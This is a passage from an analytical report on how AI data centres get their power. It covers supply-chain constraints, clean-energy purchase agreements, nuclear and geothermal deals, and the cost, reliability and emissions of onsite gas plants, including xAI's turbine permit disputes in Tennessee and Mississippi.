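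South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the world's advanced chips, had been buying more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Their manufacturers kept going by using stocks and buying from other suppliers. By the autumn there was little sign of a serious interruption at SK Hynix, whose revenue rose 32% between the second and third quarters. Higher prices could account for some or all of that rise, but a factory that had run out of helium would have had much less to sell.

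### Chinese suppliers

China dominates the supply of several materials and parts for newer data centre designs that distribute power as high-voltage direct current. This is mainly a future risk, unlike the current shortages of turbines and memory.

| Material or part | Use in a data centre | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Chips that step voltage down for racks and processors | 99% of refined supply |
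| Silicon carbide electronics | Conversion from alternating to direct current | About 50% of supply |
| Ferrite cores | Solid-state transformers | About 60% of the market |
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Absorbing sudden changes in demand | About 99% of manufacturing capacity |

The IEA also puts China's share of high-purity silicon at 95%, and almost all the factories for sodium-ion batteries, a possible alternative to lithium, are Chinese. Market share alone doesn't show how quickly buyers could switch. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so other countries could produce it, though they would need time and money to build the plants. Rapid growth by Chinese producers of silicon carbide pushed prices down, and the leading US producer went bankrupt in 2025. A company considering a new factory outside China has to expect the same competition.

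Solid-state transformers need less steel and copper but use ferrite cores, so they could ease one shortage while adding to another dependence. The exposure is limited for now because many data centres will continue to use traditional designs, and even some of the most advanced ones will distribute alternating current at 400 volts for a while. The exception is batteries, which operators are already installing in large numbers.

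### Local opposition

Some projects have money and equipment but no permission. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in total. At $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, that sum would pay for 2 to 2.5 GW of capacity, or more if the budgets left out the servers. By comparison, the 21 large US sites that the IEA tracked by satellite added less than 3 GW in a year.

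The lasting loss is probably much smaller, because delayed projects may still open and a developer that fails in one county can try another. But the opponents' concerns, mainly about the environment and electricity bills, extend beyond individual sites. The IEA warns that these concerns could also lead governments to withdraw tax exemptions and other support for data centres, which would affect even projects without local opposition.

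The IEA said in its April news release that the growing number of projects was also straining planning and regulatory systems and delaying approvals. Reviews take longer when officials have to sort serious proposals from speculative ones, even if nobody objects to the projects.

### How use could rise during the shortages

Data centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025 mainly because of decisions companies had made years earlier. A data centre that opened in 2025 probably started construction in 2023 or 2024. Its owner had ordered the transformers by then and had applied for a grid connection even earlier, when the queues were shorter.

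Some of the growth in 2025 needed no new equipment, because servers installed during 2024 ran for the whole of 2025. For example, servers with an average demand of 1 GW that started running in July 2024 would have used about 4.4 TWh that year and 8.8 TWh in 2025, adding 4.4 TWh to growth. Companies could also put more servers into sites that already had a grid connection. Much of the world's unused data centre capacity is a reserve or unusable in practice, but some of it could hold more servers.

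The turbine shortage hardly mattered in 2025, because existing power plants could generate more. Its effects will appear around 2030 if utilities still lack the plants they tried to order in 2025 and 2026. Memory chips became a constraint only in the second half of 2025, and manufacturers had stocks to draw on. They reduced these from almost four months' worth to three weeks' worth, which gave buyers extra supply equal to about three months' use, but the remaining stocks are too small for them to do this again.

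Growth also partly caused the shortages. Factories produced more turbines, transformers and memory chips than before, but orders rose faster, so buyers could face long waits even as deliveries increased.

Memory is likely to be the first of these constraints to limit worldwide growth in data centre electricity use. In the June 2026 forecast that IANS covered, data centre demand grows by nearly 26% in 2026, from 447 TWh, an increase of about 116 TWh. That is close to the 126 TWh that 25 GW of new AI servers might use in a year. If both rough figures are right, the annual increase in demand can't get much larger in 2027 unless memory manufacturers produce more or companies use their existing servers more heavily.

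## Contracts for renewable, nuclear and geothermal power

Companies that have secured chips and a grid connection still have to buy electricity, and many have promised to buy it from low-emissions sources. The agreements they sign are the best evidence of how they do so. Some oblige the buyer to pay for a plant's output for 20 years, while others only express interest in an unbuilt reactor. News reports tend to give the size of both in gigawatts, which makes them look more alike than they are.

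### How a power purchase agreement works

A PPA usually fixes the price of electricity for many years. This helps a developer finance a new wind or solar farm, because banks lend more readily against a predictable income. In one common form, the developer sells its electricity on the wholesale market and then settles the difference between the market price and the agreed price with the buyer. If the agreed price is $50 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $35, the buyer pays the developer $15. If the market price is $70, the developer pays the buyer $20, so the developer ends up with $50 in both cases. The buyer usually also gets certificates that allow it to count the electricity as its own when it reports its emissions.

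The data centre still runs on whatever the grid supplies, and Spencer and colleagues note that this often comes from gas or coal plants. They therefore distinguish the "financial" mix of electricity, which a company has bought on paper, from the physical mix it uses.

### Annual and hourly matching

The gap between the two mixes depends partly on how a company accounts for its electricity. It can compare what it bought with what it used over a whole year, which is called annual matching, or do this for every hour, which is called hourly matching.

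Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 megawatts, and its owner buys the same amount of electricity from a solar farm. The farm averages 240 megawatts for ten hours a day and produces nothing for the other 14.

| Megawatt-hours per day | Day (10 hours) | Night (14 hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre's use | 1,000 | 1,400 | 2,400 |
| Solar farm's output | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Use matched in the same hour | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

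The owner has matched 100% of its use annually but only 42% hourly. Other customers use the surplus solar power, so gas plants can run less. But where solar power is already plentiful at midday, the surplus may replace very little gas, and the data centre still depends on gas at night.

To reach 80% hourly matching, the owner would need to move 920 megawatt-hours from daytime to night every day. A battery that loses about an eighth of the energy it stores would have to take in roughly 1,050 of the 1,400 surplus megawatt-hours. A contract with a wind farm would reduce the storage needed, because wind also blows at night. The last 20% is harder because real weather varies, and a battery large enough for a dark, windless week would be mostly idle for the rest of the year.

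According to IEA cost estimates by Spencer and colleagues, portfolios of wind, solar and batteries that match up to 80% of a buyer's electricity use hour by hour can cost about the same as annual matching, but getting close to 100% usually costs more. In return, the buyer is less exposed to high market prices in the hours when its contracts supply nothing. Google and Microsoft both aim to match their hourly use with low-emissions electricity by 2030. Nuclear, hydropower and geothermal plants can make this easier because their output doesn't depend on the weather from hour to hour.

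### The volume of renewable contracts

In 2025, data centre companies signed renewable power purchase agreements (PPAs) for more than 40 TWh a year. About 40% of this was in the United States and nearly 15 TWh was in Europe, up from about 1.5 TWh in 2021. The technology sector accounted for around 40% of corporate renewable PPAs signed worldwide. Over the past five years, its share has been about 65% in the United States, just over 30% in Europe and about 20% elsewhere.

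The contracts from 2025 alone equal about 8% of the electricity that data centres used that year. The IEA's larger figure, "almost half", covers all the renewable PPAs that data centre companies have signed. A chart in the same study, which leaves out enterprise data centres, shows contracts reaching 50% of demand only in 2027. The two figures are hard to reconcile exactly, but timing is one likely reason for the difference, because a company that signs a contract in 2025 may be buying from a solar farm that opens in 2027. The "almost half" figure therefore measures what companies have agreed to buy, and some of those wind and solar farms may not be generating yet.

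### Contracts with existing nuclear plants

Companies that want steady low-emissions power have also turned to nuclear plants. AI-related companies signed PPAs for 7.1 GW with owners of existing plants between the start of 2024 and March 2026. Most of these are firm, meaning that the owner has made its final investment decision and the buyer is usually bound for up to 25 years. If the reactors run at 90% of capacity, 7.1 GW provides about 56 TWh a year, or 12% of what data centres used in 2025.

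The best known of these deals is for Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Unit 1 closed in 2019, largely because its electricity cost too much. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the 835-megawatt reactor if its owner, Constellation, restarted it. By late September 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had completed its environmental review and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation still needed an exemption and three changes to its licence, but said the work was ahead of schedule and the reactor would restart in 2027.

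The shortage of grid capacity affected even a reactor that already had power lines. In June federal regulators allowed Constellation to transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from a plant in Philadelphia, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reported.

Three Mile Island is one of three closed US nuclear plants whose owners are trying to restart them. Together they would provide 2.25 GW, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans, according to Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning had begun. The Palisades plant in Michigan is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, began loading fuel in August 2026 but paused after a fuel assembly tilted. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists,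 an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the public money should go towards fixing safety risks, because engineers designed these plants for the natural disasters of an earlier climate.

Amazon's contract with Talen Energy carries much less risk because the plant is already running. In 2025 Amazon's cloud business agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from Talen's Susquehanna plant, also in Pennsylvania. By November 2026 the contract was central to Talen's finances. Talen said in *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026) that this contract and a new one with an unnamed buyer had raised the contracted share of its gross margin to 40% through 2036.

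But Susquehanna was already supplying other customers. At 90% of capacity, 1,920 megawatts comes to about 15 TWh a year. If Amazon's new data centres use that much and the reactors produce no more than before, other plants have to generate an extra 15 TWh. If those plants burn gas, they emit roughly 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, even though Amazon can report that it bought nuclear power.

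This is the problem of additionality, or whether a contract leads to electricity that nobody would otherwise have produced. Two large deals from the autumn of 2026 do add some capacity through uprates, which increase an existing reactor's output by modernising equipment such as turbines and steam generators. Amazon agreed to buy 690 megawatts linked to the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, where an uprate will add 190 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Constellation, Amazon agree nuclear-focused power purchase deal* (2026). Days later, Google agreed to buy 890 megawatts from uprates at 11 Constellation reactors and another 2,700 megawatts from the company's existing plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Google and Oracle deals support long-term US plant operations* (2026).

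| Buyer and source | Contracted (MW) | New or restored (MW) | Expected date of new output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Three Mile Island Unit 1 | 835 | 835 | 2027 |
| Amazon, Susquehanna | Up to 1,920 | 0 | None |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | 690 | 190 | 2030 to 2032 |
| Google, Constellation plants | 3,590 | 890 | 2028 to 2032 |
| Total | 7,035 | 1,915 | |

Only about 27% of the contracted power in these four deals is new or restored, and none of that was available by October 2026.

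The strongest defence of the other 73% is that long contracts keep old plants open. The licences for the two reactors at Calvert Cliffs expire in 2034 and 2036. Constellation says Amazon's commitment will help it extend them by 20 years, which would preserve 1,790 megawatts. This argument would have been very persuasive in 2019, when cheap electricity was forcing reactors to close. It is weaker now because rising demand gives owners good reason to keep their plants running without a technology company's help.

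Contracts for existing power can also help other customers financially. Oracle plans to subscribe to part of the output of the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, if the state's regulator approves, and says it will absorb about $300 million in rising costs. The deal may lower household bills without adding any electricity.

Constellation's investment of more than $4.3 billion in uprates totalling 890 megawatts works out at about $4,800 per kilowatt, and the owner can finish the work years sooner than it could build a reactor. But uprates are also limited, because an old plant can produce only so much more power. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* argues that the United States would also have to build and restart reactors for nuclear power to grow substantially.

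Constellation has begun to respond to the demand for new supply. Martucci (2026) reports in *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates* that in November its chief executive, Joe Dominguez, described contracts that combine existing nuclear output with added batteries, generation and demand response. Demand response means paying customers to use less when supply is tight. How much such a contract adds to supply will depend on the size of these additions.

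### Small modular reactors

A small modular reactor (SMR) produces much less power than a conventional reactor, and its designers intend most of it to be built in a factory. The first units are likely to be expensive. Making many identical units should bring costs down, but only if a manufacturer gets enough orders.

Agreements between data centre companies and small modular reactor (SMR) projects grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by early 2026. Running at 90% of capacity, 45 GW of reactors would produce about 355 TWh a year, nearly three-quarters of what all data centres used in 2025. These are offtake agreements, in which a company promises to buy a planned plant's output, often only if the developer meets conditions on price, timing or permits. The IEA calls them "conditional", and they don't yet have firm financing.

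The IEA's list of recent nuclear announcements includes several memoranda of understanding, which are usually not binding, and "pre-orders" for reactors that are not yet in commercial use. One start-up, Deep Fission, announced reactors to power 12.5 GW of data centres and other large customers. If the IEA counted that in full, Deep Fission accounts for more than a quarter of the 45 GW.

Conditional agreements may still be useful. A manufacturer needs orders before it can raise money for a factory, while a buyer wants to see a working reactor before it commits billions of dollars. A loose agreement with a large, creditworthy company can help break that deadlock. But it leaves the manufacturer very vulnerable, because the buyer can withdraw at little cost if AI grows more slowly than expected. Spencer and colleagues warn that a retreat by AI companies would be a serious setback for SMRs.

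Meta has signed deals totalling more than 6 GW with Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower, but the total covers very different kinds of supply. Vistra will sell Meta power from existing reactors. Oklo's agreement is for up to 1.2 GW of new SMRs, and TerraPower's is for eight of its Natrium reactors.

TerraPower is still building its first Natrium plant, in Wyoming. The engineering company Bechtel left the project in September 2026, and TerraPower must now find a new main contractor (World Nuclear News, *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project*, 2026). TerraPower says construction will continue and the plant will still open in 2031 (Bleizeffer, *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, 2026). Changing the main contractor on a first-of-its-kind reactor seems likely to cause some delay. Meta's eight reactors would probably come later still, so they will do little for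 data centres that open this decade.

The IEA expects the first commercial SMRs to start operating around 2030, and its projections suggest they will contribute very little by then. It projects that nuclear generation for data centres will rise by only about 45 TWh between now and 2030, which fewer than 6 GW of reactors could produce. Existing plants could supply the whole increase.

### Next-generation geothermal

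Conventional geothermal plants use natural underground reservoirs of steam or hot water, which exist in relatively few places. Next-generation projects aim to use hot rock without such reservoirs. In one approach, developers fracture the rock and pump water through the cracks to bring heat to the surface. If they can do this cheaply, geothermal plants could supply steady, low-emissions power in many more regions.

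Geothermal contracts are much smaller than nuclear ones. Meta has a power purchase agreement (PPA) with Sage Geosystems for up to 150 megawatts of next-generation geothermal power. Google signed a PPA with Ormat Technologies in 2026 for up to 150 megawatts of new geothermal capacity, which the IEA does not describe as next-generation. The full 300 megawatts, running at 90% of capacity, would produce about 2.4 TWh a year, or 0.5% of the electricity data centres used in 2025.

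Geothermal power may arrive sooner than SMRs, however. Spencer and colleagues expect the first commercial next-generation project to begin supplying electricity as early as 2026 or 2027. They cite a 2023 announcement by the developer, Fervo Energy, so the date is a company target and may not reflect progress since then. Geothermal projects can also be smaller than reactors, so a developer can drill a few wells and use the results to improve the next ones without first spending billions of dollars.

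### The electricity mix in 2030

The IEA expects power plants to generate just over 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030, about twice as much as now. That is more than the 950 TWh that data centres are projected to use, presumably because some electricity is lost before it reaches them. Renewables would supply 360 TWh, natural gas about 340 TWh and nuclear nearly 120 TWh. Coal would supply about 20%, or roughly 200 TWh, mostly in China.

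These figures are estimates of the physical mix, which is quite different from the mix in the contracts. Renewable generation for data centres has to grow by more than 200 TWh to reach 360 TWh, so it is now below 160 TWh. That is less than a third of the electricity data centres use, whereas their renewable contracts equal almost half. Nobody can trace electricity from a particular plant through a shared grid, so any estimate of the physical mix depends on assumptions about which generation to assign to which customers.

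Gas generation for data centres more than doubles by 2030, adding at least 170 TWh, nearly as much as the growth in renewables. Nuclear and renewables together supply only about half of the extra electricity. This is the main reason to doubt that the industry's clean energy contracts will keep its emissions from rising.

Burning coal for electricity emits a little under one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and burning gas emits around 0.4 tonnes. At those rates, the 2030 mix would produce about 190 million tonnes from coal and 140 million from gas. The total of 330 million tonnes fits the IEA's projection of about 350 million in 2035, and would be roughly 1% of the carbon dioxide the world's energy sector now emits. The calculation leaves out methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines, which would make the climate effect larger.

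Companies may report a much smaller increase in emissions. A company that buys enough renewable electricity to match its annual use can report almost no emissions from electricity, even if its data centres run on gas every night.

### The "energy maker" claim

In April 2026 Birol said that AI was "still an energy taker" but was also becoming an "energy maker". In the IEA's news release, he gave next-generation reactors, flexible data centres and long-duration energy storage as examples of the solutions AI was driving forward.

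The claim is premature as a description of what companies have built, at least for nuclear power. By October 2026 none of the three closed US plants had restarted. The first of Google's uprates with Constellation is due by 2028, and SMRs are further away. Companies sometimes describe such plans as achievements. Google's head of energy writes in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Peterson Corio, 2026) that the company has "enabled" more than 1.5 GW of new US nuclear capacity. That total includes the Constellation uprates and the restart of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, so nearly all of it is still to come.

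Wind and solar power offer better support for Birol's claim, although he did not mention them. Technology companies have signed contracts on a scale that few other buyers can match, and developers have used such contracts to finance new projects. It is hard to tell how many of those projects would have gone ahead anyway. A solar developer with a good site and a scarce grid connection might easily find another buyer, in which case the technology company has displaced that buyer without adding to supply. The sector's 65% share of US renewable PPAs is consistent with its contracts either adding supply or displacing other buyers.

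The growth in electricity demand that leads companies to sign clean energy contracts also encourages utilities to order gas turbines. Developers plan more than 100 GW of gas plants at data centre sites, though they may never build many of them. In the IEA's projections, data centres remain large net consumers of electricity, and their extra demand keeps fossil fuel plants running.

Birol's claim is easier to defend if it refers to innovation. Early buyers who pay a premium for a new technology can make it cheaper for later buyers, as governments' early support for solar panels did. Data centre companies can afford that premium unusually easily, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI hardware and delays are very expensive. But manufacturers learn by building, and they can't build much with only conditional agreements. The 45 GW of SMR agreements will be much better evidence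 for the claim once buyers start to replace them with binding contracts and developers secure construction financing.

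## Gas-fired power plants built at data centres

New reactors are years away and grid connections can take just as long, so some developers plan to generate electricity from gas at their data centres. Spencer and colleagues report about 5.6 GW of this onsite capacity under construction, more than 70 GW in development and another 21 GW proposed, almost all of it in the United States. The figures come from Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks power plants worldwide. Onsite plants for data centres make up more than a third of the gas-fired capacity that US developers are planning or building.

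Much of the planned equipment is small by power industry standards. It includes aeroderivative turbines, which are lightweight and based on jet engines, and reciprocating engines, which use pistons. Both start quickly, and developers can add them a few at a time. Where limits on noise or air pollution are strict, some developers use fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it.

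### What satellite images show

Spencer and colleagues also looked for the plants in satellite images, as they did for the largest AI data centres. They could track 63 plants, with a total planned capacity of 50 GW.

| Stage | Share of capacity, February 2025 | Share of capacity, February 2026 | Capacity in February 2026 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | Nearly 90% | 75% | About 38 |
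| Site preparation | 1% | 10% | About 5 |
| Structures visible | 6% | 11% | About 5.5 |
| Complete or nearly complete | 5% | About 5% | About 2.5 |

About 7 GW of this capacity moved beyond the planning stage in a year, but the completed share did not change. That is slow progress for plants whose main attraction is speed, though small turbines and engines can be installed quickly once a site is ready.

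The images show structures at plants totalling about 5.5 GW, which supports the register's figure of 5.6 GW under construction. They can't show whether turbines have arrived or are running. The sample probably also makes the pipeline look more advanced than it is, because vague proposals without an exact location can't be tracked from above.

### Newer counts of planned plants

Planned gas capacity at data centres has grown a great deal since the IEA's study. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that the research firm BloombergNEF counted 114 GW of planned onsite gas plants worldwide in March. By November its count was 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Martos (2026) updated Global Energy Monitor's figures in *U.S.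 gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives figures from Cleanview, another tracking firm.

| Tracker and date | Area | Operating (GW) | Under construction (GW) | Planned or under construction (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | World | 2 | 7.5 | 114 |
| Global Energy Monitor, August 2026 | United States | Not given | 16.9 | 189 |
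| Cleanview, October 2026 | United States | 4.9 | 15.8 | Over 115 |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | World | Not given | Not given | 181 |

Global Energy Monitor's and Cleanview's estimates of the gas-fired capacity planned at data centres in the United States differ by more than 70 GW, but their estimates of the capacity under construction, which trackers can check against permits and images, differ by only about 1 GW.

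Some of the increase in the capacity Cleanview lists as under construction may be work that started before the firm recorded it. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, wrote that this capacity had roughly quadrupled since June. That implies about 4 GW in June, yet Global Energy Monitor found 16.9 GW in its data for the first half of the year.

Many of the other plans are still vague. More than half of the data centre projects in Global Energy Monitor's register name no manufacturer for their turbines or engines, and almost a quarter have no start year. Martos said it was nearly impossible to tell which proposals had a real chance. Historically, about 30% of proposed US gas projects have started operating, according to an Axios article that Human Progress quotes. At that rate, 57 GW of the 189 GW would be built, but the rate comes from a period when far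 fewer developers were competing for turbines, and it doesn't show how long the successful projects took.

### The Tennessee site and its air permits

Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest data centre to have relied mainly on its own power plant. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built it and at first powered it with more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines. The company scaled these back when a 150-megawatt grid connection came online, along with 150 megawatts of backup batteries. Colossus is the best evidence that onsite gas can power a data centre until a grid connection is ready, because its computers were working before the grid could supply them.

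xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis supercomputer site before it had an air permit. More than 30 of them were temporary and ran under a 364-day exemption, the Tri-State Defender reported. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines, which have a combined capacity of 247 megawatts according to Particle.news' *xAI Wins Permit to Operate Gas Turbines at Memphis Supercomputer Site*. xAI told the television station WREG that its emission controls would make the plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country".

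The civil rights organisation NAACP and the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green appealed against xAI's air permit. According to the Memphis Flyer, their lawyers argued that turbines had operated without a permit before the county approved any. On 15 December 2025 the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal six to one, leaving the permit in place. The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI’s air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical* (2025) reported that board members had doubts about the turbines and might change the county's policy.

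A similar dispute just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, is still in court. xAI's power plant there supplies Colossus 2, a second data centre in Memphis. The NAACP alleges in its complaint that the company installed at least 27 turbines without permits between August and December 2025, with a capacity of 495 megawatts. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, half a mile from homes.

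In its defence, xAI points to the state's environmental regulator, which told the company in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. In March 2026 the regulator issued a permit for 41 turbines, according to a press release from the NAACP (2026), which has appealed against that permit too.

The federal judge in the case, Debra Brown, ruled on 30 October 2026 that the turbines did not count as mobile sources and that the suit could proceed (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She had already refused a US Justice Department request to end the case. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*).

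The outcome matters for other developers because much of xAI's speed came from the exemptions. Waiting for its Mississippi permit would have delayed the start of turbine installation by about seven months. That is far shorter than a five-year wait for a grid connection, but the Southaven permit covers a plant that was already standing, and a regulator might take longer to review a new one.

### How many turbines a reliable gigawatt needs

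Data centres typically aim to have power 99.999% to 99.9999% of the time. The lower target allows just over five minutes without power a year, and the higher one about 30 seconds. A single gas turbine is available for only 85% to 95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance, so an onsite plant needs spare turbines.

Suppose a data centre needs 1 GW and its plant uses 100-megawatt turbines, each available 95% of the time. Ten turbines would be enough if they all worked, but all ten would be available together only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With *n* turbines, the plant falls short whenever fewer than ten are working. If they fail independently of one another, the binomial formula gives the probability:

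P(shortfall) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 0 to 9

Here *k* is the number of turbines working, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* turbines from *n*. With 14 turbines, for example, there are 2,002 ways to have exactly nine working, with a combined probability of 0.039%. The probability that nine or fewer are working is 0.043%, or about 225 minutes a year.

| Turbines | Capacity (GW) | Shortfall per year | Time with full power |
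|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.3 | 27 hours | 99.69% |
| 14 | 1.4 | 225 minutes | 99.96% |
| 15 | 1.5 | 28 minutes | 99.995% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 3 minutes | 99.9994% |
| 17 | 1.7 | 20 seconds | 99.99994% |

Reaching 99.999% therefore takes 16 turbines, or 1.6 GW, which is within the IEA's range of 1.3 to 1.7 GW for each gigawatt of demand. At 85% availability, it takes about 21 turbines, or 2.1 GW. This is 31% more capacity, within the 25% to 45% increase that the IEA finds.

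Smaller turbines need less spare capacity because each breakdown removes less power, but they cost more per kilowatt. At the IEA's prices, the plants that reach 99.999% with turbines available 95% of the time compare as follows:

| Turbine size (MW) | Turbines needed | Total capacity (GW) | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 1.4 | $3.5 billion |
| 100 | 16 | 1.6 | $3.2 billion |
| 200 | 10 | 2.0 | $3.3 billion |
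| 300 | 9 | 2.7 | $3.9 billion |

The cheapest three differ by less than 10%, so the choice between them may depend more on which turbines a developer can get.

The calculation assumes that turbines fail independently. But if they share a gas pipeline, an interruption stops all of them at once, including the spares. A pipeline that failed for one day every ten years would shut the turbines down for an average of 144 minutes a year, more than 40 times the shortfall calculated for 16 turbines. Developers can guard against this with diesel generators, on-site fuel tanks or turbines that also burn oil, all of which add to the cost. Extreme cold or a design fault in one model of turbine could also disable several machines at once.

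Other simplifications make the calculation too pessimistic. Operators can schedule maintenance for one turbine at a time, and a data centre seldom needs its full gigawatt. The calculation also expects the turbines alone to meet the 99.999% target, which data centres on the grid meet with the help of batteries and backup generators. In advanced economies with weaker grids, customers lose power for five to ten hours a year. An onsite plant with 14 turbines would have fewer hours of outage, and similar backup equipment could cover those.

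### What the electricity costs

Spencer and colleagues compare plants by levelised cost, the average price per megawatt-hour that would cover building, running and fuelling a plant over its life. They assume that turbines convert 40% of the energy in gas to electricity, that capital costs 7% a year and that the data centre has a load factor of 70%. They also assume that gas costs $4 per million British thermal units (MBtu) and that a 100-megawatt turbine costs $2,000 per kilowatt to build and $20 per kilowatt a year to operate and maintain.

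One megawatt-hour equals 3.41 MBtu, so at 40% efficiency the plant burns 8.53 MBtu of gas, costing $34, for each megawatt-hour it produces. A 1 GW data centre with a load factor of 70% uses 6.13 million megawatt-hours a year, and the owner has to spread the cost of all the turbines, including the spare ones, over that amount.

The IEA does not state how long the plant lasts. If it lasts 20 years, the owner must recover 9.4% of the capital cost every year to repay the investment with a 7% return. For the 1.6 GW plant, which costs $3.2 billion, this is $302 million a year.

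| Cost per MWh, 20-year life | 95% availability (1.6 GW) | 85% availability (2.1 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | $34 | $34 |
| Capital | $49 | $65 |
| Operation and maintenance | $5 | $7 |
| Total, before rounding the parts | $89 | $106 |

Both totals are above the $60 that large industrial customers pay in some of the cheapest states, including Texas and Louisiana. But the second total is far below the $180 to $220 that the IEA gives for turbines with 85% availability. Turbine size doesn't explain the gap, since even 300-megawatt turbines would raise the total only to about $126.

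A shorter plant life could explain it. If the owner had to recover the whole investment in six years, the cost at 85% availability would be about $185, and in five years $208. Both are within the IEA's range. A period that short might suit a plant that runs only until the data centre is connected to the grid, but the calculation leaves out the resale value of the turbines, which should sell well given the long waiting lists for new ones.

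The IEA's European estimate also suggests that the difference lies in fixed costs. At Europe's 2025 gas price of around $12 per MBtu, fuel costs $102 per megawatt-hour. The lowest European estimate is $190, which leaves $88 for other costs. A plant with 14 turbines, available 95% of the time and lasting 20 years, would need $48 to cover them. If the IEA had assumed much worse fuel efficiency, the difference would be larger in Europe than in the United States, but it appears to be smaller.

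Other assumptions could roughly double the fixed costs. The IEA may have included equipment beyond the turbines, such as pipeline connections, pollution controls and batteries. It may also have assumed that the data centre would fill up slowly while its owner paid for the whole power plant from the start. Without the full calculation, $180 to $220 is better read as the cost of a short-lived or heavily equipped plant than as the normal cost of onsite gas power.

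The IEA's main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because onsite gas costs more than cheap grid power in every version of the calculation. In Europe it also costs more than the $150 that industrial customers pay on average, which helps explain why nearly all the projects are in the United States.

### Whether onsite power is faster

Developers accept the higher cost because they expect to open sooner. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* estimates that an AI data centre could earn as much as $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue per gigawatt each year. At the top of the IEA's range, a 1 GW site would pay almost $1 billion a year more for electricity than it would at $60 per megawatt-hour. Ten years of that premium would total less than the revenue that one extra year of operation might bring in. Revenue isn't profit, but equipment worth tens of billions of dollars also loses value while a data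 centre sits idle.

A data centre may also rely on its own gas plant only temporarily. Amazon says it has designed a large off-grid site in Texas to switch to grid power when a connection becomes available. The turbines can then serve as backup, as some did in Memphis, or reduce the site's demand on the grid when supply is tight.

The IEA says onsite generation isn't clearly a faster way for data centres to get power at scale. Large turbines have waiting lists of about five years, permits can be slow, and some regions lack pipeline capacity. An onsite plant also has to follow AI servers' rapid changes in demand, which requires batteries and careful engineering. SemiAnalysis, which is generally impressed by onsite gas, says permitting has already delayed one of the gigawatt-scale sites Oracle is building for OpenAI's Stargate project.

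A shortage of skilled labour is another obstacle. A manager at the energy company Voltus told Latitude Media that building an independent power system for a data centre is harder than forecasts assume, because too few people can do the electrical work. BloombergNEF expects most data centres to have grid connections.

The evidence from 2026 supports the developers more than the IEA's argument suggests, at least for small equipment. SemiAnalysis found 12 suppliers that had each won US data centre orders for more than 400 megawatts of onsite gas generation, or at least 4.8 GW in total. According to Martos, the engine capacity in development for data centres more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW. Engine makers have shorter waiting lists than turbine makers, though 45 GW of orders may eliminate that advantage.

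Whether a developer saves time therefore depends on what equipment it buys and where it builds. A site with a nearby pipeline and a supply of engines may open years before it could get a grid connection, but one that needs several large turbines from the leading manufacturers could wait until 2031, by which time the grid connection might be ready.

### Fuel efficiency and emissions

The generating equipment that can be installed soonest tends to use more fuel for the same electricity. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from its gas turbines to make steam and generate more electricity, but it takes longer to build. *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions* (Hausfather, 2026) cites Cleanview's tracker, which lists simple turbines without this second stage at around 46% of off-grid data centres and reciprocating engines at 34%. Global Energy Monitor puts the two technologies'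 combined share at nearly half of planned capacity, well below Cleanview's 80% but much higher than the 17% for other gas projects worldwide.

Hausfather estimates that off-grid sites have 60% to 80% higher emissions, counting leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from equipment and gas fields. BloombergNEF estimates that the planned US plants could emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035 if developers build them all, Newsroom America reports. That is 152 million tonnes more than if the same data centres used the grid.

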